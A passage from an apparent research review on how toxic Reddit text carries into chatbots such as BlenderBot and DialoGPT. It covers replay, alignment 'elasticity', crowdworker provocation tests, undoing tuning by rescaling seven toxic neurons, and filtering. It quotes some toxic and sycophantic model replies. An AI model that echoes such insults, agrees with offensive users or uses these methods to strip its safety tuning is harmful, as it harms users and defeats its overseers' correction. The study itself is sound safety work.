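The alternative is to penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained weights:

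$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tune}}(\text{clean corpus}) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{pre}} \rVert^2$$

θ denotes the current weights, θ<sub>pre</sub> the weights at the end of pretraining, and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't require access to the source corpus, which helps when fine-tuning a model whose training data is private. It gave nearly the same perplexity as replay but preserved less knowledge, and on DailyDialog it made the model even less sensitive to missing context than ordinary fine-tuning did.

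The penalty limits changes to the weights, whereas replay acts directly on the predictions. The penalty's weakness is that it counts changes of the same size equally in every direction, even though a small change to some weights can alter the replies far more than a large change to others. When He and colleagues plotted the models on two-dimensional maps, the fine-tuned weights lay very close to the pretrained ones, but the models' predictions lay far apart.

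More recent work suggests that replay can help with the new task, even when performance on the old one doesn't matter. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into fine-tuning helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data, though only 1.09 times for code. Replay also raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent. It helped most when the target material was rare in pretraining, and it no longer helped when three-quarters of the code had already appeared in pretraining. Reddit already contains plenty of chat, so replay would probably improve the chat of a model pretrained on it less than it improved the news-trained model's.

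### Replaying a toxic corpus

Replay has a drawback when the source corpus is toxic, because it keeps training the model on the text that fine-tuning should counteract. If 1 percent of the source replies are hostile and the clean corpus has none, ordinary fine-tuning shows the model no hostile replies, but the schedule above shows it 4,000 in the first pass and 10,840 over three. Hostile replies are systematic noise, so replay keeps reinforcing the pattern behind them.

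Replay may also make a model easier to provoke, even if the replayed text is harmless. He et al. sent hostile messages to their news-and-DailyDialog model with replay and reported the worst of ten replies. To "i will kill", it answered "i will kill you". They attribute this to the pretrained models' greater sensitivity to context, which is one of the skills replay restored. But they give only a few chosen examples and no rates, so they did not show that replay made hostile replies more common than ordinary fine-tuning did.

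The weight penalty doesn't expose the model to hostile text, but it keeps its weights close to values learned from such text. Replaying only a filtered part of the source corpus is probably a better compromise. The replayed text can also come from a different corpus. Llama's pretraining data is private, so Kotha and Liang used public substitutes, and replay still helped.

### Drift back towards the source corpus

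Later training can undo what fine-tuning achieves. Conversations with users don't change a finished chatbot's weights, but developers often fine-tune a released model again for another purpose. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that such a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A compression program can use the model's probabilities to store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Lowering the training loss therefore shrinks the compressed file. When a model of limited size compresses a huge dataset and a tiny one together, fitting the huge one saves the most space.

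Ji and colleagues then add a third dataset, much smaller than either, to represent later fine-tuning. If *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the first fine-tuning set, they derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, and *l* is the size of the new dataset relative to the fine-tuning set. Θ means the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more. For BlenderBot, *k* is about 3,300 if we count utterances, so its fit to the clean corpora should worsen thousands of times faster than its fit to Reddit.

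That number is hard to take literally, because the derivation assumes that one model fits all the data jointly, whatever the order. If only the size of the datasets mattered, fine-tuning would hardly have changed BlenderBot, and the junk tweets in the "Brain Rot" experiment would hardly have harmed Llama. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is a different assumption, about how probability is spread over possible texts.

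Their experiments are more persuasive than the theory. In one, they saved a model after each third of its fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier replies gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example). The two directions also use different target texts, so the loss may be lower simply because the earlier versions' replies are easier to predict.

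In their other main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster in the second stage and ended up worse. The drop was quick at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They did not follow a model through its whole training because of the cost.

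### Replies to the elasticity argument

Reversal also happens in the good direction. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers and then on harmless ones, and the harmful behaviour faded within a few steps. Their theory gives two influences on the share of wanted replies: the new training data, and a rebound that depends on the model's current state. In its simplest form the rebound is

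$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i)^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{-}_i)^2$$

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of a wanted and an unwanted reply, and the sums run over the possible next tokens within each kind of reply. Suppose 90 percent of replies are wanted. If they all start with the same token, the first term is −0.9. If they start with ten equally likely tokens, it is only −0.09.

The effects of fine-tuning on narrow data should therefore wear off faster. Huang and colleagues found that models that had learned safe answers from a fixed template lost them faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The effects of fine-tuning on crowdworkers' chat may also wear off quickly, because such chat has its own stock phrases, but nobody in this work tested it.

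Huang and colleagues also found that earlier training still affects a model after its behaviour has been reversed. They took models whose safety scores had fallen back to about the pretrained level and trained them on safe answers again. The models that had received more safety training the first time relearned faster, which would not happen if they had all simply returned to the pretrained state. The same held for harmful behaviour, so a chatbot that seems to have lost a bad habit may need only a few bad examples to pick it up again. These experiments used limited data, and they test the theory's predictions without directly measuring the forces it describes.

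*Alignment Pretraining* offers evidence both for and against the idea that models are pulled towards what they learned in pretraining. It tested 6.9-billion-parameter models on choosing between a good and a bad action in scenarios involving AI systems. Making about 1 percent of the pretraining data synthetic stories of well-behaved AI cut bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. Models with and without the stories then had the same further training on about 4 billion tokens of conversation, followed by preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, those pretrained on the stories made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those without them.

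Extra stories of badly behaved AI raised the model's rate of bad choices from 45 to 51 percent before the later training, but afterwards it behaved better than the model without those stories. This may be because a model with a clear picture of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. If the pretraining data simply pulled the model towards the behaviour it described, the extra stories would have made the model behave worse after the later training too.

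Teaching a behaviour in both stages seems to make it last longer. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), models that had learned to check their replies for safety only after pretraining quickly lost the habit under hostile fine-tuning, but not under harmless fine-tuning. The choice of later examples may also matter. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity argument to individual examples and attributes most of the reversion to those that differ sharply from the model's predictions.

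### When longer pretraining makes forgetting worse

Pretraining on a bigger corpus usually gives a better model, but the advantage may disappear after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

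The cause they propose is that longer pretraining leaves the weights more sensitive to any change, even random noise. They work this out for a small linear network that learns features one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Learning a feature of size σ removes an error of σ², but later noise of strength γ passes through the new weights and adds 2*d*γ²σ, where *d* is the width of the network. The net change in loss is

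$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of size 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.24, but learning one of size 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Late in pretraining, only small features remain to be learned, so stopping earlier would have given a lower loss. In the same theory, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights delays the turning point, but the model learns the new task less well.

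Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute forgetting more to the learning rate than to the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which moves the model into a sharper region, where small changes to the weights have large effects. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, forgetting jumped when the rate began to fall. Among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less. Rofin and colleagues note that their evidence about the pretraining rate is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

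Token count may still matter. In their controlled experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and the longer runs were still more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so these experiments do not fully separate the effect of token count from that of low learning rates. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the rate constant to the end in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. These models could look worse before fine-tuning than models trained with a decaying rate, but they were better after it.

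Early chatbots were probably at little risk of overtraining. The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot was trained on about 37 reply tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B showed harm from overtraining at about 2,500. Today's small models are at greater risk because developers often train them on far more tokens per parameter.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, combine these findings in one approximation:

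$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

Halving the distance the weights move during fine-tuning cuts forgetting to a quarter, and halving the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction cuts it in half. Watts and colleagues reduced the curvature with a method that updates the weights using the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code, the method reduced the rise in pretraining loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Using it only late in the training of a 1-billion-parameter model reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics.

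When the pretraining corpus is noisy, less forgetting can have a drawback as well as a benefit, because a model that retains more of its pretraining may also remain better at predicting insults. Watts and colleagues measured forgetting in their small models as a rise in the loss on pretraining text, and that loss also rises when a model gets worse at predicting insults.

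## How toxic language passes from the corpus to the chatbot

Fine-tuning on clean dialogue makes a chatbot much less toxic in friendly conversation. It helps less when the conversation is already hostile. In a test built from attempts to provoke chatbots, the fine-tuned BlenderBot did no better than the pretrained-only one. This is probably because hostile replies in the source corpus are systematic noise, and the clean corpora contain too few hostile messages for the model to learn to answer them differently.

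### Flag rates before and after fine-tuning

Roller and colleagues had the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot reply to Reddit threads and ConvAI2 conversations before and after fine-tuning. They checked these replies, and replies written by people, with a list of unsafe words and a neural classifier trained to recognise unsafe messages. The table shows the percentage of replies that each method marked as unsafe; the classifier's percentage is the flag rate.

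| Replies from | Reddit, word list | Reddit, classifier | ConvAI2, word list | ConvAI2, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.9 | 18.5 | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| Pretrained-only model | 4.4 | 17.8 | 0.10 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

On Reddit threads, the pretrained-only model's flag rate was almost the same as Reddit users'. On ConvAI2's friendly chats, its rate was three times the crowdworkers', so some of the toxic language it learned from Reddit carried over into polite conversation.

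Fine-tuning cut the flag rate by 87 percent on ConvAI2 contexts but by only 47 percent on Reddit contexts. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, whose flag rate fell from 8.1 to 1.8 percent on 2,000 ConvAI2 contexts and from 19.3 to 10.0 percent on 2,000 Reddit contexts. The larger proportional drop came on contexts that resemble the fine-tuning data, which included ConvAI2.

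A flag rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which contexts the chatbot was replying to. If nine in ten of its conversations resembled ConvAI2 and one in ten resembled Reddit, the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model would have an overall flag rate of 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 10.0, or about 2.6 percent. Nearly two-fifths of the flagged replies would come from the Reddit-like conversations.

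Reply length also affects the flag rate. When Xu and colleagues made DialoGPT write at least 20 tokens per reply, its flag rate fell from 21.4 to 10.0 percent on Reddit contexts but rose from 4.4 to 7.9 percent on ConvAI2 contexts. On Reddit contexts, the minimum length changed DialoGPT's flag rate about as much as fine-tuning changed BlenderBot's.

### What word lists miss

The word list caught only a quarter of what the classifier flagged in the pretrained-only model's replies to Reddit threads. Many offensive replies contain no offensive word. For example, when someone told the fine-tuned BlenderBot that women belong in the home, it answered "They sure do" and said it wished it had more time to spend with them.

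DialoGPT's developers filtered its training data with a blocklist of offensive phrases, and the model learned to avoid such phrases. In Xu and colleagues' test on Reddit contexts, the word list flagged 0.1 percent of DialoGPT's replies, but the classifier flagged 21.4 percent. That was slightly more than for the pretrained-only BlenderBot, whose corpus had no such filter.

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers read DialoGPT's replies to 2,000 Reddit threads. The workers judged 179 of the replies offensive. A lexicon of 378 offensive words and patterns matched only six of those replies (3.35 percent), compared with 66 percent of the offensive comments by Reddit users.

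Blocking listed words during generation hardly helps either. Xu and colleagues tried this on the fine-tuned BlenderBot with two word lists, and the flag rate on Reddit contexts fell only from 10.0 percent to 9.1 percent with one list and 7.9 percent with the other. The model still produced much the same replies in other words.

### A test built from provocation

Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to hold 14-turn conversations with chatbots and try to draw out unsafe replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and for unsafe ones they estimated how much of the population would object. Three other people then checked the labels. The final set had 5,784 conversations with 78,874 utterances. About 40 percent of the utterances were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those.

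Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers catch easily. When new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages and got more unsafe replies. They also got better at eliciting unsafe replies as a conversation went on, because they learned what worked on that bot. In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15 percent with each utterance, so they were more than five times as high at the fourteenth utterance as at the second.

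Overall, the bots were still more likely to reply offensively to offensive messages (about a third of the time) than to safe ones (12.9 percent of the time).

The adversarial test uses 180 of these conversations, none of which are in the training data for safety classifiers. Xu and colleagues cut each conversation short, had every model write the next reply, and asked three people to judge each reply. The table shows the results for models without safety training, as percentages of replies. The last three columns group the unacceptable replies by how much of the population the judges thought would find them unsafe.

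| Model | Acceptable | Unsafe to under 10% | Unsafe to under half | Unsafe to over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2.7B, pretrained only | 57.2 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| BlenderBot 2.7B, fine-tuned | 55.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| DialoGPT | 52.8 | 9.4 | 15.0 | 22.8 |
| DialoGPT, 20-token minimum | 61.7 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 | 59.4 | 8.9 | 15.0 | 16.7 |

The pretrained-only BlenderBot gave 103 acceptable replies out of 180, and the fine-tuned one gave 99. This difference could easily be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so fine-tuning may have had a modest benefit or done modest harm. But the result rules out a benefit as large as the one in friendly chat. If fine-tuning had cut unacceptable replies by 78 percent, as it cut flags on ConvAI2 contexts, their share would have fallen from 42.8 to about 10 percent. Even the 48 percent cut seen on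 Reddit contexts would have lowered it to about 22 percent.

The test may be somewhat unfair to the fine-tuned model. The test conversations come in equal numbers from six chatbots, all versions of the fine-tuned BlenderBot, five of them with added safety or bias controls. The workers therefore looked for weaknesses in fine-tuned models, not for weaknesses specific to the pretrained-only one. The earlier bot turns in each conversation were also in the fine-tuned style, which may have made the pretrained-only model more polite. A fairer test would include an equal number of attacks on the pretrained-only model.

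Even so, 45 percent of the fine-tuned model's replies were unacceptable. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), reports "serious safety issues" in GPT-2, DialoGPT and BlenderBot.

### Copying and agreeing

Chatbots often repeat what the user has just said. In one test conversation, a user said they made fun of old people for being gross. DialoGPT replied "They are gross", and the fine-tuned BlenderBot agreed in nearly the same words. Roller and colleagues warn that filtering the training data would not solve this, because a model can copy an insult from the user even if the insult never appeared in that data.

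A model can also endorse an insult without repeating it. Baheti and colleagues studied this with Reddit threads from May to October 2019. They took 1,000 threads at random, half from Reddit as a whole and half from forums known for toxic content. They added another 1,000 whose last comment a classifier rated as probably offensive. DialoGPT and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 each added a reply. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier one. A label of "offensive" or "agrees" counted if at least two of the five chose it.

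Reddit users agreed with 42 percent of offensive comments but only 13 percent of safe ones. An automatic analysis of 5 million threads gave a similar ratio of three to one. Both models had learned a weaker form of this tendency and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people read a comment and 1,000 of them agree with it. If 5 percent of those who agree reply, but only 0.5 percent of the rest do, the comment gets 50 replies in agreement and 45 others. More than half the replies agree with the comment, although 90 percent of its readers did not. A model trained on these replies learns only from the 95 people who wrote them, because the corpus doesn't record the readers who stayed silent.

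Next, they compared DialoGPT with the fine-tuned BlenderBot on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. Two people judged each reply, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | Plausible | Offensive | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% |
| BlenderBot, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% |

BlenderBot was half as offensive as DialoGPT but agreed slightly more often, frequently with openings like "I know right?" One of its clean corpora, Empathetic Dialogues, trains a model to be a supportive listener, which might encourage it to agree whatever the other person says.

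However, the difference in agreement is small, with BlenderBot agreeing in 65 replies and DialoGPT in 53. BlenderBot also disagreed twice as often. A third of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context, so they could hardly express agreement or disagreement. BlenderBot may have agreed more often partly because it was better able to follow the conversation.

A better test of fine-tuning compares the same model before and after. Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on Reddit replies that a classifier had rated safe, and tested it on 500 threads ending in an offensive comment. According to their classifiers, offensive replies fell from 29.6 to 16.0 percent, but replies agreeing with the offensive comment rose from 13.8 to 18.4 percent. When they fine-tuned it only on replies that were both safe and neutral, agreement fell to 9.0 percent. Removing offensive replies from the fine-tuning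 data was thus not enough to make the model agree less often with offensive comments, and the remaining replies also had to be neutral.

How much harm a reply does by agreeing with an offensive comment is a matter of judgment, since a vague "I know right?" may be an endorsement or just a reflex. In the 2,000 labelled threads, 91 percent of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment counted as offensive. But on the 250 threads, BlenderBot agreed in 26.0 percent of its replies and was offensive in only 13.6 percent, so the judges must have found at least 48 percent of its agreeing replies inoffensive.

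### Features that tuning bypasses

Fine-tuning can also suppress toxic language without removing the parts of the network that produce it. The evidence comes from preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied its internal effects on GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model.

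Each layer of this network contains a block of 4,096 neurons. The block updates the model's internal state *x* by adding

$$\sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the weights of neuron *i*. The product *x* · *k*ᵢ measures how well the current state matches what the neuron responds to. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. The result sets how strongly the neuron adds *v*ᵢ, which makes some tokens more likely and others less.

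Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, using over 500,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. This gave them a direction in the network that represents toxicity. They then looked for neurons whose *v*ᵢ pointed the same way. One promoted swear words, and another words like "idiots" and "smug". Subtracting the first neuron's *v*ᵢ from the final state lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so these neurons influence what the model writes.

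Next, they tuned the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The score fell to 0.208 after about 6,000 pairs, but the weights of the toxic neurons barely changed. Small changes across earlier layers shifted the internal state so that it no longer matched *k*ᵢ well, so the toxic neurons were less active.

If tuning lowers *x* · *k*ᵢ from 4 to 0.4, the neuron's output falls from about 4 times *v*ᵢ to about 0.26 times *v*ᵢ, although *v*ᵢ itself is unchanged. Multiplying *k*ᵢ by 10 brings *x* · *k*ᵢ back to 4. Lee and colleagues did this to just seven neurons, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. This shows how easily someone with access to the weights can undo the tuning. It is weaker evidence about how the tuning worked, because such a large change might also make an untuned model more toxic.

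The toxic neurons explain only a small part of the drop in toxicity after tuning. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. In each untuned model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-tuning activity levels. This produced only 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity that tuning achieved in GPT-2, 17 percent in Mistral 7B, 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

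The rest came from tiny shifts across the network. After tuning, slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, for a net reduction. Many of the neurons that contributed less push against toxicity and had become more active. When Yang and colleagues set all the neurons that contributed less to their tuned activity levels, they reproduced between 85 and 121 percent of the reduction, depending on the model.

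Both papers find that tuning leaves the toxic neurons' weights almost intact. This is consistent with a chatbot staying polite until someone finds a context its tuning did not cover. It is uncertain whether the same thing happened in BlenderBot. Preference tuning penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, which Lee and colleagues suggest keeps the changes small and spread out. BlenderBot's fine-tuning had no such penalty, though its low learning rate also limited how far the weights could move.

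### Newer models and heavier tuning

Current models get far more training after pretraining than BlenderBot did, and this training reduces toxicity under provocation. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared two pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave the models unfinished texts to continue and scored the results with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The table shows what they call toxicity probability, in percent.

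| Model | Non-toxic prompts, pretrained | Non-toxic prompts, tuned | Toxic prompts, pretrained | Toxic prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 2.6 | 98.8 | 62.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7 | 4.7 | 99.5 | 79.3 |

Tuning cut toxicity by 87 and 78 percent on non-toxic prompts, but by only 36 and 20 percent on toxic ones. BlenderBot showed the same gap between friendly and hostile contexts. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because the paper defines toxicity probability as an average score, yet reports 99.5 percent for Mistral, which is impossible for an average when the maximum score is 0.86. The figure is probably the share of prompts that led to toxic text. The toxic prompts also tested how models continue an unfinished insult, which is a different task from answering one.

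Instruction-tuned models can still produce toxic language. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that includes hostile statements about minority groups, and found that between 33.7 and 39.5 percent of their responses were toxic. Tuning aimed directly at toxicity can reduce it more. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training text makes a model toxic and uses those estimates to reduce toxicity. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the method reduced toxicity about as much when applied after pretraining as during it.

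Pretraining on more toxic text doesn't always make the finished model more toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They then applied either supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning with general-purpose data. The table gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen and on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text.

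| Test and 4chan share | Pretrained only | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| ToxiGen, 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |

Before tuning, the model pretrained on data with 10 percent 4chan text was more toxic than the one pretrained without any, but after tuning it was less toxic. The benefit was large for preference tuning and small for supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to BlenderBot's second stage. At 20 percent, the benefit remained but was smaller.

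Their explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things, and that tuning can then suppress it without disturbing much else. In support of this, simple classifiers were better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones when they read the internal states of a model trained with 4chan text. The sharp difference between 4chan posts and filtered web pages may also matter. Hostility on Reddit is mixed in with ordinary conversation, often in ordinary words, so it might be harder for a model to separate.

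All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the four papers tested the leading assistants of 2026. Heavier tuning clearly works better than fine-tuning on BlenderBot's clean corpora did, but these results don't show how much toxicity remains in the largest models under pressure.

### Errors in the classifiers

Almost all of these numbers depend on automatic classifiers, which are least reliable on the conversations that matter most, those in which people try to provoke a bot. The classifier behind BlenderBot's flag rates comes from a 2019 project by Dinan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues tested one version from that project using F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are unsafe with the share of unsafe messages that get flagged. It scored 89.0 on standard single messages but 48.3 on conversations in which people tried to provoke a bot. A new classifier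 trained on such conversations scored 80.8 on them.

Classifiers also perform worse on text written by models. The best one Baheti and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.71 on all messages in their test threads, but only 0.67 on GPT-3's replies and 0.49 on DialoGPT's. It also overestimated how offensive BlenderBot was. On threads ending in an offensive comment, it flagged 19.6 percent of BlenderBot's replies, while human judges found 13.6 percent of a smaller sample offensive.

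Errors like these can distort a comparison even when the same classifier scores both models. If a share *p* of replies is truly unsafe, and the classifier catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then

$$\text{flag rate} = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The share of BlenderBot's replies that the classifier flagged as unsafe fell from 8.1 to 1.8 percent. If the classifier catches 60 percent of unsafe replies and raises no false alarms, the true rate fell from 13.5 to 3.0 percent, a 4.5-fold improvement. If it also flags 1.5 percent of safe replies, the true rate fell from 11.3 to 0.5 percent, a 22-fold improvement.

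Fine-tuning may also change *r* and *f*. A fine-tuned model probably swears less in harmless replies, which would reduce false alarms. If more of its remaining unsafe replies are polite agreement with something offensive, the classifier will miss more of them. Both changes would lower the flag rate even if the share of unsafe replies stayed the same.

Human judgment is also an unreliable standard. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.53 for Xu and colleagues' labels of offensive or safe, and 0.42 for those of Baheti and colleagues, or 0.32 on chatbot replies alone. Xu and colleagues used only English-speaking raters in the United States, and they warn that labels based on agreement among raters may miss what offends a minority.

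Dialect is another source of error. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that features of African American English are associated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. A classifier trained on such data is likely to flag harmless messages in that dialect. This could affect the comparison between BlenderBot's two versions. If Reddit contains more of the dialect than crowdworkers' chat does, fine-tuning would make the model use it less, and the flag rate would fall even if the model became no less hostile. Neither Roller and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report checking for this.

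## Removing toxic text before training or teaching the model to answer it

Developers can delete toxic text from a source corpus, keep the toxic messages but pair them with safe replies, or leave the corpus unchanged and correct the model afterwards. Deletion makes a model much less toxic after pretraining, but fine-tuning on clean dialogue probably removes most of that advantage over an unfiltered model. Safe replies help more than deletion when users provoke the model, as long as they also appear in the last stage of training. Leaving toxic text in can be useful, but so far this has been shown only in small models and with stronger correction than BlenderBot's second stage provided.

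### Deleting comments or authors

Xu and colleagues compared deleting toxic text with teaching safe replies in 400-million-parameter chatbots, because running so many experiments on the 2.7-billion-parameter model would have cost too much. In one version of the Reddit corpus, they deleted every training example in which a safety classifier flagged the context or the reply, which left 70 percent of the data. In another, they deleted everything by users who had more than 12 percent of their posts flagged, which left 30 percent. For the safe-reply version, they replaced the replies in half of the flagged examples with an offer to change the subject and deleted the other half.

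They pretrained a model on each version and fine-tuned it on BlenderBot's four clean corpora. The table gives flag rates (%) on Reddit contexts and perplexity on ConvAI2.

| Treatment of the Reddit corpus | Flag rate, pretrained only | Perplexity, pretrained only | Flag rate, fine-tuned | Perplexity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 17.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Authors deleted | 11.1 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
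| Flagged examples deleted | 5.8 | 17.2 | 6.8 | 13.1 |
| Safe replies | 0.05 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Safe replies, some also in fine-tuning | – | – | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Safe replies, three times as many in fine-tuning | – | – | 0.2 | 13.4 |

Before fine-tuning, deleting flagged examples cut the flag rate by almost two-thirds and did not affect perplexity. Deleting all of an author's posts instead removed more than twice as much data but reduced the flag rate less than half as much. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of Reddit's toxic language comes from people who are usually polite, so no single author stands out. Perplexity hardly changed even with 70 percent of the corpus removed, so there was apparently more Reddit data than a model of this size needed.

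After fine-tuning, the two deletion methods gave nearly the same flag rate. The table doesn't include a fine-tuned model pretrained on unfiltered data, which is the important comparison. Fine-tuning cut the flag rates of two other sizes of BlenderBot on Reddit contexts by almost half. As a rough guess, a similar cut would take the unfiltered 400-million-parameter model from 15.9 to a little over 8 percent. Deleting flagged examples would then lower the flag rate by less than 2 points after fine-tuning, compared with 10 before it, so fine-tuning would have removed about 85 percent of the measured harm from unfiltered pretraining data.

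Xu and colleagues argue that developers must filter the pretraining data because a model can retain offensive language even after fine-tuning on clean data. They may be right, but their experiment lacks the model needed to measure how much filtering helps a finished chatbot.

Deletion also removes the hostile messages in a dialogue along with the hostile replies, so the model never learns how to respond to hostility. Chatbots receive a lot of hostility. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found almost 30 times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. A model that has never seen an insult may also respond to one by repeating it.

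### Replacing the reply

The safe replies take the form "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", followed by one of 1,087 harmless topics chosen at random. In one training example, the message "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" originally had an equally hostile reply. The safe reply changes the subject to Party City, an American chain of party shops.

The flag rate was as low as 0.05 percent partly because the model changed the subject far too often. If the classifier flagged 30 percent of the examples and half of those got a new reply, about 18 percent of the remaining training examples taught the model to change the subject. Its word overlap with real ConvAI2 replies (F1) fell to 0.072, less than half the unfiltered model's 0.153.

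Fine-tuning on clean dialogue fixed this problem but undid the safety training. F1 rose to 0.187, but the flag rate jumped to 13.2 percent, about twice that of the models trained with toxic text removed. The clean corpora contain no such changes of subject, so it makes sense that the model stopped making them. It is less clear why it became more toxic than those models, since its pretraining data had no flagged replies either. Mixing enough safe replies into the fine-tuning data lowered the flag rate to 0.2 percent, with almost no loss of F1.

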